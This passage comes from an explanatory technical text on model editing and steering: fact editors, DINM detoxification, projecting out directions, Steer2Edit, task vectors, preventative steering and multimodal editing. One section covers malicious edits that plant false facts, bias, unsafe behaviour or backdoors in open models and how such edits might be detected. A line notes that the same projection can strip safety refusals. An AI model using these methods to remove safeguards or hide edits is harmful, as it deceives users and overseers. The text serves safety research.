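for those keys, whatever ΔW is. The directions that P keeps form the null space of the preserved keys, meaning the directions in which they have no component.

Suppose the vectors in the example had a third entry that is zero in every stored key, while the new key is (1, 1, 1). P keeps only the third entry, so the update changes only the third column of the matrix. This adds the missing (2, 0, 0) for the new key and nothing for the stored ones. With only the original two entries, the stored keys span every direction, so the edit would be impossible. Real keys have some component in every direction, so AlphaEdit treats directions where those components are very small as free. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only keys that resemble the sample. Repeated editing can still damage a model, as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*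 (2024) reports for earlier methods.

### What the edited model has learned

A high success rate doesn't mean the model uses the new fact sensibly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods of this kind, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They tested the edited models on the negated prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" would now be the wrong continuation.

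On a version of CounterFact, Llama-3-8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 95.6% and 73.1%. Editing with the negated sentence made little difference. A model taught that the language was *not* English still usually answered "English" to the ordinary question.

The models also had to judge whether a sentence stating the new fact was true. Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT completed 93.4% of the original sentences with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly, which is worse than guessing.

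The team suspects that the edits tie the subject's name directly to the new answer, largely regardless of the words in between. The evidence from negation is mixed, since on another dataset MEMIT produced the new answer for only 6.2% of negated prompts. Unedited language models can also handle negation poorly. The true-or-false result is harder to dismiss. A developer who edits a fact should test the edit with both negated prompts and true-or-false questions.

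### Why a behaviour is harder to edit

ROME and MEMIT need a subject whose last token supplies the key. The weather prompt has a possible subject, "ECMWF", but an edit there would at best correct the package names for that one organisation, and the model would still invent names for others. Flattery is even harder to edit this way, because the prompts that provoke it may have no words in common.

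Attack prompts also lack a clear subject, so Wang and colleagues left ROME and MEMIT out of their tests on harmful answers. A developer can still pick a token to serve as the subject and apply the formula, but the result may be useless, as it was when ROME almost stopped Llama-3.1-8B from naming real packages.

The replacement is also harder to specify. "Paris" is one short answer, and gradient descent can find an output vector that produces it. A refusal with reasons, or an honest review of an essay, is a long text that has to vary with the prompt.

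### DINM: comparing a safe and an unsafe answer

DINM (detoxifying with intraoperative neural monitoring), the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't need a subject. It starts with one attack prompt, a safe response and an unsafe response. The model processes both responses, and DINM compares the residual stream after each layer:

distance at a layer = length of (h for the safe response − h for the unsafe response)

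The layer with the largest distance is the one it edits. Within that layer, it trains only the second MLP matrix, the same kind of matrix that ROME changes, and freezes everything else. The training takes a few steps of gradient descent on

loss = c × (−log p(safe response)) + KL term

where c is a constant and the KL term covers an ordinary question. DINM also adds a short instruction to the end of every user's prompt, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. The instruction stays in place when the edited model is in use.

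The team tested DINM with SafeEdit, their set of harmful questions and attack prompts. In the table, generalised defence is the average share of safe answers across the four tests with changed inputs, and the general score is the average of the fluency, question answering and summarisation scores.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat: generalised defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat: general score | Mistral-7B: generalised defence | Mistral-7B: general score |
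|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.51% | 28.03 | 47.30% | 24.34 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 74.04% | 28.19 | 57.38% | 26.11 |
| MEND | 62.47% | 27.82 | 66.12% | 25.65 |
| DINM | 86.74% | 26.29 | 96.84% | 21.71 |

DINM gave the best defence on both models, and its advantage was largest against new attack prompts. When both the question and the attack changed, the edited Llama model answered safely 77.5% of the time, twice as often as after fine-tuning one layer. These results were impressive for a method that uses one example, but they date from 2024 and cover two small models that are now old.

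The general score understates the harm to the model's other abilities because it averages three measures on different scales. Mistral's summarisation score fell by about a fifth, from 16.43 to 13.01. The team also noticed that DINM often made a model repeat sentences, and later work has questioned how many of the edited models' "safe" answers are meaningful.

Wang and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. The averages below also include the prompt used for the edit, so they differ slightly from those above.

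| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.70% | 46.10% |
| Added instruction only, no training | 64.75% | 71.64% |
| Training a random layer | 80.26% | 67.88% |
| No added instruction | 81.74% | 80.33% |
| No KL term | 89.96% | 97.40% |
| Complete DINM | 88.59% | 96.55% |

The instruction alone accounts for about half of the improvement on each model, without any change to the weights. Removing the KL term made the defence slightly better and barely changed the general scores, so a KL term based on one ordinary question was apparently too little to protect the model's other abilities.

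Training a random layer was much worse than training the chosen one, especially on Mistral, where it did worse than the instruction alone. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that finding the right layer is very important.

### Does locating the response help?

Hase and colleagues had already cast doubt on that idea for facts. If a fact sits in a particular layer, editing that layer should work better than editing others. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME to edit it separately at nine layers. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

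Tracing results did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many of the facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but the edits still worked.

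The team then tried other kinds of edit that might fit tracing better. One, erasing a fact, is close to suppression because it lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying another. Across all kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. It helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as tracing, but even there a developer would have done better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

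A likely explanation is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In the team's words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing shows where information passes during a run, but not necessarily where changing the weights would work best.

This is consistent with the original tracing results. Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, and on average both the tracing effects and the best edits were in the middle layers. Their finding that the subject's last token is a good place to edit also holds on average. But a single fact's trace does not predict the best layer for editing that fact.

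DINM's test with random layers shows that some layers are much better to edit than others, which Hase and colleagues also found, but it doesn't show that DINM succeeds because of how it chooses the layer. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, so the largest distance between two responses will often be in a late layer. DINM may therefore be choosing much the same region every time, and a fixed late layer might work as well. Comparing DINM's choice with the best fixed layer, selected on validation prompts, would test this.

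The evidence on facts is also limited, because Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and two models with at most six billion weights, and behaviours may work differently. Choosing which weights to edit by their effect on the target can help, as BOUND's choice of matrices did for package names. The most dependable procedure is to try several layers and keep the one that does best on validation prompts, as one would when tuning a learning rate.

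### Moral judgements

In CounterMoral, Ripa and Davies apply fact editors to moral judgements by phrasing them as facts, with an action as the subject and a judgement as the answer. The unedited model might complete "Cheating on an exam demonstrates" with "dishonesty", and the edit changes this to "creativity". They deliberately chose odd targets to make the edits difficult. The dataset has more than 1,200 such edits, based on four ethical theories, and GPT-4 wrote most of the material.

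Several methods were tested on GPT-2 XL, including IKE, which puts examples of the edit in the prompt without changing the weights. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Edited prompt | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

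ROME scored perfectly on the edited prompt but failed on nearly three-quarters of the reworded actions. It did much better when only the verb changed, for instance from "demonstrates" to "exemplifies". The likely reason, according to Ripa and Davies, is that ROME takes its key from the words for the action, and a rewording such as "bending the rules during an exam" doesn't contain the words "cheating on an exam".

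LoRA did best on both kinds of rewording. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral judgements may be spread more widely through the weights than facts are, but the wording problem alone could explain ROME's result. All the methods appeared to leave neighbouring judgements almost unchanged, although they call their test of this limited. Changing the word a model uses to complete a sentence also doesn't show that the model will act differently.

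### The conduct of agents

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses model editing to change the behaviour of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks and make decisions. It calls this approach Behavior Editing. Some edits change what the agent does in a described situation, and others change how it judges an action. For an editor like ROME, the situation or action takes the place of the subject. The paper's benchmark has 1,001 scenarios, ranging from everyday manners to dilemmas without an obvious right answer.

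ROME and fine-tuning were both effective at changing a model's response to a particular moral scenario. A single edit could also raise or lower the model's accuracy on many scenarios that were not part of the edit. Accuracy changed most on questions about justice and virtue, and least on questions about duties and rules.

A developer who wants an agent to behave better in general might welcome such a spread, but in a precise edit it is a failure of locality. A change meant to stop an agent from lying to customers might also alter its answers about fairness at work, so the retain set should include moral questions unrelated to the edit.

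Huang and colleagues couldn't change the weights of commercial models, so they asked for the desired behaviour in the prompt instead. Requests for good conduct worked better than requests for bad conduct, which newer models resisted more than older ones did. These results are little evidence of how the same models would respond to edited weights, because a model can't refuse a change to its weights as it can refuse an instruction in a prompt.

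### Using the same tools to do harm

An editing formula works equally well whether the target value is helpful or harmful. Huang and colleagues made agents more selfish and hostile with the same methods that made them kinder. They warn that such edits can be hard to detect, but didn't test any defences. Meng and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that someone could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model.

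An attacker's obvious route is to download an open model, edit it and publish it under a harmless name. In *EditRisk-Bench* (2026), Mao, Lin and colleagues tested edits that planted false facts, prejudice and unsafe behaviour. They also reviewed earlier studies, some in which edits to a small number of responses weakened a model's safety training and others in which edits installed backdoors.

In Mao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, ROME raised the share of planted answers from 22.0% to 99.1% on the targeted questions and from 22.1% to 58.4% on related ones. They conclude that malicious edits largely preserve a model's general abilities and are therefore difficult to notice. However, their locality score for ROME was only 41.7%, so these edits also affected much besides their targets. A user could discover this by comparing the edited model's answers with the original's, but only with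 access to both models.

ROME's update may also be detectable from its structure, because every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same vector. In the worked example, the rows are (0.4, 1.6) and (0, 0). *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one pattern to identify the edited layer, and uses the altered matrix to infer the kind of fact changed. The pattern is specific to rank-one updates, so a check based on it could miss an attacker who used ordinary fine-tuning.

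## Subtracting a direction from activations or weights

A single direction in activation space often captures much of what flattering replies have in common inside the model. A developer who has found this direction can remove it from the activations while the model runs, or change the weights so that the layers write less of it into the residual stream. ROME is less suited to flattery because it needs a subject to edit, and the prompts that provoke flattery don't share one.

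### Finding the direction

The simplest recipe is a difference of means. One runs the model on examples that show the behaviour and on similar examples that don't, saves the activations at some layer, and computes

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction d of length 1. If the activations average (5, 6) on flattering replies and (2, 2) on honest ones, then v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and d is (0.6, 0.8).

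Averaging over many examples gives a more robust vector than comparing a single pair of opposed prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026). The two sets of examples should differ only in the behaviour, because any other average difference between them also becomes part of the vector. For example, if the flattering replies are longer than the honest ones, v will partly represent length.

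The other recipe trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from an activation vector h whether the reply is sycophantic:

P(sycophantic) = σ(w·h + b)

Training the probe finds the w and b that best separate the two sets, and w divided by its length is the direction. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, prefer probes because their accuracy on validation data is a guide to where in the model to intervene. With a difference of means, the only way to find out is to try each place.

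### Subtracting and projecting

The first operation subtracts the same vector from every activation, with a strength c that the developer chooses:

h′ = h − c·d

The second, projection, measures how much of d each activation contains and removes exactly that amount:

h′ = h − d(d·h)

For the output (2, 1), the component along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2d therefore gives the same result as projecting out d, but the two operations differ for outputs whose component along d is not 2.

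| Output | Component along d | After subtracting 2d | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (4, 2) | 4 | (2.8, 0.4) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (−2, −1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Fixed subtraction leaves half of the component in the second output and gives the third output, which had none, a negative component. With flattery, this could make the model needlessly contrary. Projection leaves the third output unchanged, but zero isn't always the neutral amount. The mean of the honest replies above is (2, 2), which has a component of 2.8 along d, so projecting to zero moves the model beyond ordinary honesty.

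### Writing the projection into the weights

A layer's contribution to the residual stream is Wz, where z is the vector that enters the layer's last matrix W. Projecting d out of this contribution gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The right-hand side is an ordinary matrix multiplication, so the developer can calculate the new matrix once and save it. A factor a between 0 and 1 sets the strength:

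W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

For an input with Wz = (2, 1), the edited matrix returns (0.8, −0.6) when a = 1 and (1.4, 0.2) when a = 0.5. Keeping d out of the stream altogether requires editing every matrix that writes to it: the token embeddings, the attention output matrices and the second MLP matrices. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, point out that a fixed subtraction can't go into W this way. It would have to change the constant b, which the layers of many recent models lack.

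Adding the component along a direction, instead of subtracting it, strengthens a behaviour. Glass and colleagues used this to reduce long-windedness. They found a direction d for brevity and amplified it with W′ = W + a·ddᵀW. When they asked five models for very brief summaries, the edit cut the average reply from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Later fine-tuning can weaken such effects. In early tests, amplifying by a = 1 in every layer produced broken text, so they chose a separate strength for each layer that shortened the replies while keeping the KL divergence low. Amplification cannot change an output that has no component along d.

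The same operation can remove a model's safety refusals.

### Sycophancy in the attention heads

An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Genadi and colleagues tested whether sycophancy is easier to steer in these heads, in the MLP layers or in the residual stream. They asked two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. After each answer, the user replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model then changed to incorrect ones.

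Probes for sycophancy reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma's residual stream, at layer 15, and 97.3% in its MLP layers. Among the attention heads, only a few in the middle layers gave high accuracy, but steering those heads away from the sycophantic direction worked best.

| Method | Sycophancy rate, Gemma-3 | Sycophancy rate, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
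| Random direction in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in the MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

On Llama, steering the attention heads in a random direction lowered the rate by nine points, more than steering the MLP layers or the residual stream along the probe directions did. So a probe can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a direction that is useless for steering. The chosen heads attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, which may explain why steering them helps, though this evidence is only correlational.

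The instruction was more effective than it appears in the table, and a developer should try it before steering. It raised the accuracy of Gemma's first answers from 52.4% to 62.8%, while steering hardly changed it. On Llama, accuracy after the objection was 48.2% with the instruction and 49.3% with steering. Steering also helped less on two other sets of questions, where it lowered the sycophancy rate by between 1 and 8 points.

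One of the examples also shows that steering can correct the answer without stopping the flattery. Asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, the unsteered Gemma gave in to the user and chose the Stegosaurus. With steering, it still told the user "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and apologised, but then gave the right answer, humans. This is consistent with treating the habits that make up sycophancy separately.

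### Steer2Edit: a separate strength for each component

A projection applied everywhere also changes heads and neurons that have little to do with the behaviour. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the steering vector to set how much to change each head and neuron, where a neuron is one key-value pair of an MLP layer.

Let v be a difference of means that points towards the wanted behaviour, such as truthfulness, and let v̂ be v divided by its length. Sun and colleagues compute a separate v for the attention output and the MLP output of every layer. W is the matrix through which one head writes to the residual stream, or the value vector of one neuron, and h is its input. Each component gets a rank-1 change

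ΔW = λukᵀ

which shifts its output by λ(k·h)u. The derivation settles u, k and λ in turn.

1. The output direction u should affect nothing except the wanted behaviour, so the shift must have no part perpendicular to v. That leaves only u = v̂.
2. The input direction k determines which inputs trigger the change. The component already contributes vᵀWh = (Wᵀv)·h along v, more for some inputs than for others. Sun and colleagues want the change to follow the same pattern, so they choose the k for which k·h correlates most strongly with this contribution. The correlation is perfect when k points along Wᵀv.
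3. The strength λ depends on the component's usual role. If μ is its average input, then g = cos(v, Wμ) is positive for a component that usually writes towards v and negative for one that writes against it.

To find the strengths, they maximise

sum of [gλ − ρ(α|λ| + (1 − α)λ²/2)]

over all components, where ρ and α are constants. The first term rewards changes that fit the component's role, and the others penalise large or numerous changes. For a positive λ, setting the derivative to zero gives g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ = 0. A negative λ works the same way, so the solution is

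λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

This is a soft threshold. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a component changes only if |g| exceeds 0.16. A component with g = 0.10 stays the same, one with g = 0.20 gets λ = 1, and one with g = −0.26 gets λ = −2.5, which shrinks its contribution against v.

The projection formula uses the same two directions, because v̂v̂ᵀW equals v̂(Wᵀv̂)ᵀ. Steer2Edit adds a method for choosing the strengths. Several models stopped working when Sun and colleagues removed the method's threshold, so that every component changed, or when they replaced the cosine in g with a plain dot product, which gave too much weight to layers with large activations.

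According to the paper, at equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by an average of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. The safety results for Llama-2-7B-Chat include ITI and AUSteer, two methods that steer only selected parts of the model, each at a setting chosen to balance safety and accuracy.

| Method | Attack prompts refused | Average accuracy on other tasks |
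|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| AlphaEdit on one layer | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| ITI | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

The edited model also refused 66.4% of the harmless but alarming prompts in OR-Bench, up from 60.1%. Ordinary steering with about the same rate of false refusals stopped only 60.5% of the attacks. In the truthfulness test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct preferred the true answer 53.1% of the time, up from 40.3%, but its accuracy on other tasks fell from 65.8% to 62.7%.

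These are better trade-offs, but the model can still lose much of its ability on other tasks. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, refusals of attacks rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 48.3% to 26.9%, a loss few developers would accept. The method needs a search over ρ and α but no gradient descent. Sun and colleagues ranked the settings by their effect on the target behaviour.

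The best edits for safety and truthfulness changed a small number of attention heads, which fits the sycophancy results. Shortening the model's reasoning required changing MLP neurons across many layers. Making replies briefer may therefore require editing much more of the model than making them honest.

Sun and colleagues also trained rank-1 LoRA modules on the same good examples, with almost no effect in any of the three settings. They attribute this to limited capacity, but a rank-1 adapter could represent exactly the change that Steer2Edit makes. All the heads in a layer share the output direction v̂, so their edits together make a rank-1 change to the attention output matrix, and the same holds for the neurons and the second MLP matrix. The more likely cause is the training, which used a small set of good replies and no bad ones, whereas the steering vector draws on both. Full fine-tuning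 on these examples did raise refusals, but often by making the model refuse harmless requests. A LoRA run with a loss on bad replies and a retain term, like BOUND's, would have been a stronger baseline.

### Model Surgery: changing when neurons switch on

Steer2Edit changes what a component writes. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, change the keys instead, and with them the conditions under which a neuron switches on. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from Llama-2-7B's activations, which it did with about 90% accuracy. They then picked the 16,384 keys, out of 352,256, that pointed most nearly opposite to the toxic direction w, and added a multiple of w to each:

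new key = old key + α·w

These neurons normally stay off while the model writes something toxic. After the edit, they tend to switch on, and their values make the output less toxic. The edit changes about 67 million weights, or 1% of the model, and took half an hour, including training the probe.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | ToxiGen toxicity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 |
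| LoRA fine-tuning | 34.4 | 86.7 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 8.5 | 68.7 | 35.6 |
| Subtracting the probe from the last layer's output | 15.9 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Model Surgery | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 |

LoRA looks worse here than it should because some toxic comments in its training data were labelled "non-toxic". DPO is the stronger competitor, with slightly better general ability but clearly more toxicity on ToxiGen.

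Choosing the right keys helps. Adding the probe to random keys lowered the first toxicity score to 15.0 but left the second at 74.5. The more obvious edit, subtracting the probe from the keys most similar to it, gave scores of 34.8 and 79.9.

The subtraction strength, α, must also be chosen carefully. Given a prompt describing a woman berating a man in public, the original model continues with the insult "sexist pig". At α = 0.9, the model called him a "sick" and "dangerous" man. At α = 1.0, it called him a "suffering male" and a "suffering male artist", which makes little sense, though a toxicity classifier may well rate it as non-toxic.

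### Subtracting the weights that produce a behaviour

Directions exist in weight space as well. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed training a copy of the model to show the unwanted behaviour and then moving the original the opposite way. If θ stands for all the original weights and θ_bad for the weights after this training, the task vector and the new model are

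τ = θ_bad − θ

θ_new = θ − λτ

If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.58 during the bad training, its τ is 0.08. With λ = 0.5, that weight in the new model is 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46. The developer chooses λ using validation data.

Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on highly toxic comments and scored 1,000 texts from each version of the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

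| Version | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model, as it did on TOFU. The subtracted vector comes from ordinary, stable training, and λ limits how much the weights change.

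The method worked less well on a larger model. In Wang, Yue and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, subtracting a task vector reduced toxicity from 51.4 to 17.3 but also lowered general ability from 35.9 to 31.5. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) attributes such losses to a component that the toxic vector shares with vectors for unrelated tasks. Training a model to write toxic comments also improves its general writing ability, and subtracting the whole vector removes some of that improvement. Subtracting only the rest of the vector, without the shared component, reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on other tasks.

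Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, had already applied the same idea to LoRA modules, in a method called Ext-Sub (extraction before subtraction). They trained a good module on ordinary instructions and a bad one on toxic or untruthful replies. For each row of the two updates, p in the good module and n in the bad one, they calculated

- the shared direction: s = p/|p| + n/|n|
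- the part of n that lies along s: (n·s)s/|s|²
- the remainder: e = n − (n·s)s/|s|²
- the new row: p − λe

For p = (2, 0) and n = (0, 1), the shared direction is (1, 1), the part of n along it is (0.5, 0.5), and the remainder is (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the remainder from p with λ = 1 gives the new row (2.5, −0.5), whereas subtracting all of n would give (2, −1).

On 200 test instructions, half of them toxic, LLaMA-7B with the good module gave toxic answers to 12.5%. Direct subtraction lowered this to 10.0%, and Ext-Sub lowered it to 6.0%. With a good module trained on a different dataset, direct subtraction raised the rate from 14.5% to 16.0%, while Ext-Sub lowered it to 10.5%. Direct subtraction also damaged the text once λ went much above 0.6. Even at 0.6, a model with the untruthful module subtracted said that a tortoise is faster than a hare and repeated at length that tortoises move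 slowly and steadily.

Contrastive weight steering is another way to cancel the shared part. It trains two copies of the model, one to flatter and one to be frank, and subtracts the difference between their weights. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) finds an activation steering vector that approximates the effect of a trained weight update. A developer could use such a vector to try out a weight change without saving it.

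### Keeping a trait out during training

New training data can introduce an unwanted behaviour. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on customer conversations may also teach it to flatter. Using the trait's direction during training can keep the model from learning much of the trait.

The direction subtracted is usually a persona vector, which represents a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. A language model answers suitable questions, first with instructions to show the trait and then with instructions to avoid it. A second model discards the answers that don't fit, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of remaining answers.

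Preventative steering then adds this vector to the residual stream during training, even though the aim is to reduce the trait. Suppose fitting the training texts requires a trait component of 5 and the model's activations have a component of 1. Ordinary training would push the component up. If steering adds 6, the total is 7, so training pushes the model's own component down. After training, the developer removes the vector, and the model shows less of the trait than it would have after ordinary training.

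In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using training replies full of malicious advice. A judge model scored how evil the resulting model's answers were, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 with preventative steering. With milder training data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the direction matters. The gradient along the persona vector changed sign, as the simple account predicts, but cancelling that part of the gradient weakened the protection without eliminating it, so something else must also contribute.

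Steering also interferes with other things the model should learn. To test this, Grant and colleagues put all the malicious replies in capital letters. Ordinary training produced 99.4% capitals, while preventative steering produced only 50.8%. Stronger steering almost completely blocked both the evil trait and the capitals. A company might find that its model didn't learn the flattery in the customer conversations but also missed much of the product knowledge.

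The protection is weaker and less predictable for sycophancy. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic and hallucinated replies, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy was 28% on Llama-3.1-8B, 60% on Qwen2.5-7B and 76% on Qwen2.5-14B, while hallucination stayed at 70% or more on all three. General knowledge barely changed, but how readily the models answered harmful requests did, so testing only knowledge would have missed this side effect.

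Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does the opposite and projects unwanted directions out during training. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, first fine-tuned a model normally and looked for the main directions in which its activations had changed. They read the texts that activated each direction most strongly and marked the ones that stood for unwanted concepts, such as violence or secrecy. Then they trained the original model again without those directions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the operation as

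h ← h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. With a single column, this is the projection from the start of this discussion. It also blocks the gradient along those directions, so training has to find a solution that doesn't use them. When training ends, the model runs without any projection.

The main test was fine-tuning on code with security holes, which can make a model misbehave on topics unrelated to programming. With CAFT, this misbehaviour was 18 times rarer in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6 times rarer in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and both still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples didn't achieve this, and removing random directions worked less well than removing hand-picked ones. CAFT also helped when every training example contained a misleading cue, such as a link between gender and profession in a task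 about pronouns. In some of these tasks, accuracy on examples with the cue reversed rose from near 0% to near 100%.

Both methods can suppress a trait without rewriting the training data, but CAFT depends on people recognising the right directions. It failed on a task that required separating two similar points of grammar, because the team couldn't find a direction for each. A model may also represent the concept in directions the projection doesn't remove, or learn a different unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to target. For known misbehaviour, kh4dien and colleagues say that adding examples of good behaviour is probably more effective.

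## Editing vision-language and image-generating models

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, and image-generating models produce them. Both have parts that text-only models lack, so developers have more places to make a change. The unwanted output can also come back in more ways, because a subject suppressed in text may still appear in a picture.

### Models that read pictures

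A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and replies in text. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A connector (or projector) converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the picture's vectors and the text tokens as one sequence.

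A developer can edit the weights of a vision-language model's encoder, connector or language model. Changing the language model can affect responses to any prompt, while changing the encoder or connector affects only responses to prompts that include a picture, because plain text doesn't pass through them.

An edit made through text may not work when the input is an image. ROME, for example, computes its key from the subject's name. A photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this in?" doesn't contain the name, so the edited layer may never receive a matching key. *Can Knowledge Be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (Fang, 2025) tested five editing methods on three models and found that edits transfer imperfectly between text and images.

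Researchers therefore split generalisation and locality in two:

- text generalisation: the edit works with the same picture and a reworded question
- image generalisation: it works with the same question and a different picture of the same thing
- text locality: answers to unrelated questions without a picture stay the same
- image locality: answers about pictures outside the edit stay the same

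The last definition is harder to meet with some test inputs than with others. Wu and colleagues use pictures that look similar to the edited one but show something else. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses unrelated pictures and questions. It scores locality as exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence of the edited model's distribution from the original model's, so a model whose predictions haven't changed scores 1. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and "no" falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the score is about 0.80.

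*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds two tests of portability. The first checks whether a model that has learned to recognise an object can describe it without a picture, and the second checks whether the model can combine recognition with other facts about the object.

### When an edit changes the name but not the recognition

Wu and colleagues show why such further tests matter. In their example, an edit makes a model answer "Donald Trump" when shown a photograph of Joe Biden. The edit should change only the link between the picture and the person. But after most kinds of edit, the models also tended to answer "Donald Trump" when asked "What is the full name of Biden?" without a picture.

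To find out what had happened, the team showed the models the edited pictures and asked for facts about the people in them, such as where they went to university. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. "Names confused" is the share of text questions about the old person that the model answered with the new person's name, and "old facts" is the share of picture questions that it answered with facts about the old person.

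| Method | New name for the picture | Text locality | Image locality | Names confused | Old facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 32.4% | 100% | 100% | 26.1% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuning the language model | 99.4% | 59.3% | 24.3% | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Fine-tuning the visual part | 99.9% | 100% | 18.8% | 26.1% | 51.2% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 81.4% | 86.8% | 97.2% | 92.1% |
| IKE | 100% | 53.0% | 14.4% | 66.9% | 45.4% |

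MEND scored very well on the standard measures, but the edited model still gave Biden's university as often as before. It apparently still recognised the original person and had learned to attach a new name. Fine-tuning the visual part left text answers unchanged, as the model's design implies, but it changed most answers about similar-looking pictures. Wu and colleagues found that the model confused names much less when edits were restricted to the stage where it links pictures to people.

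These were deliberate errors of fact, but suppression could have the same effect. A model that learns to withhold the name of a person in a photograph might also stop answering ordinary text questions about that person. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and mitigating transient blindness in multimodal model editing*, agree that tests adapted from text editing overstate success. *MC-MKE* (2025) tested four multimodal editing methods and found that all of them were limited in keeping a model's knowledge consistent across text and pictures.

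### M-ORE: many corrections in a row

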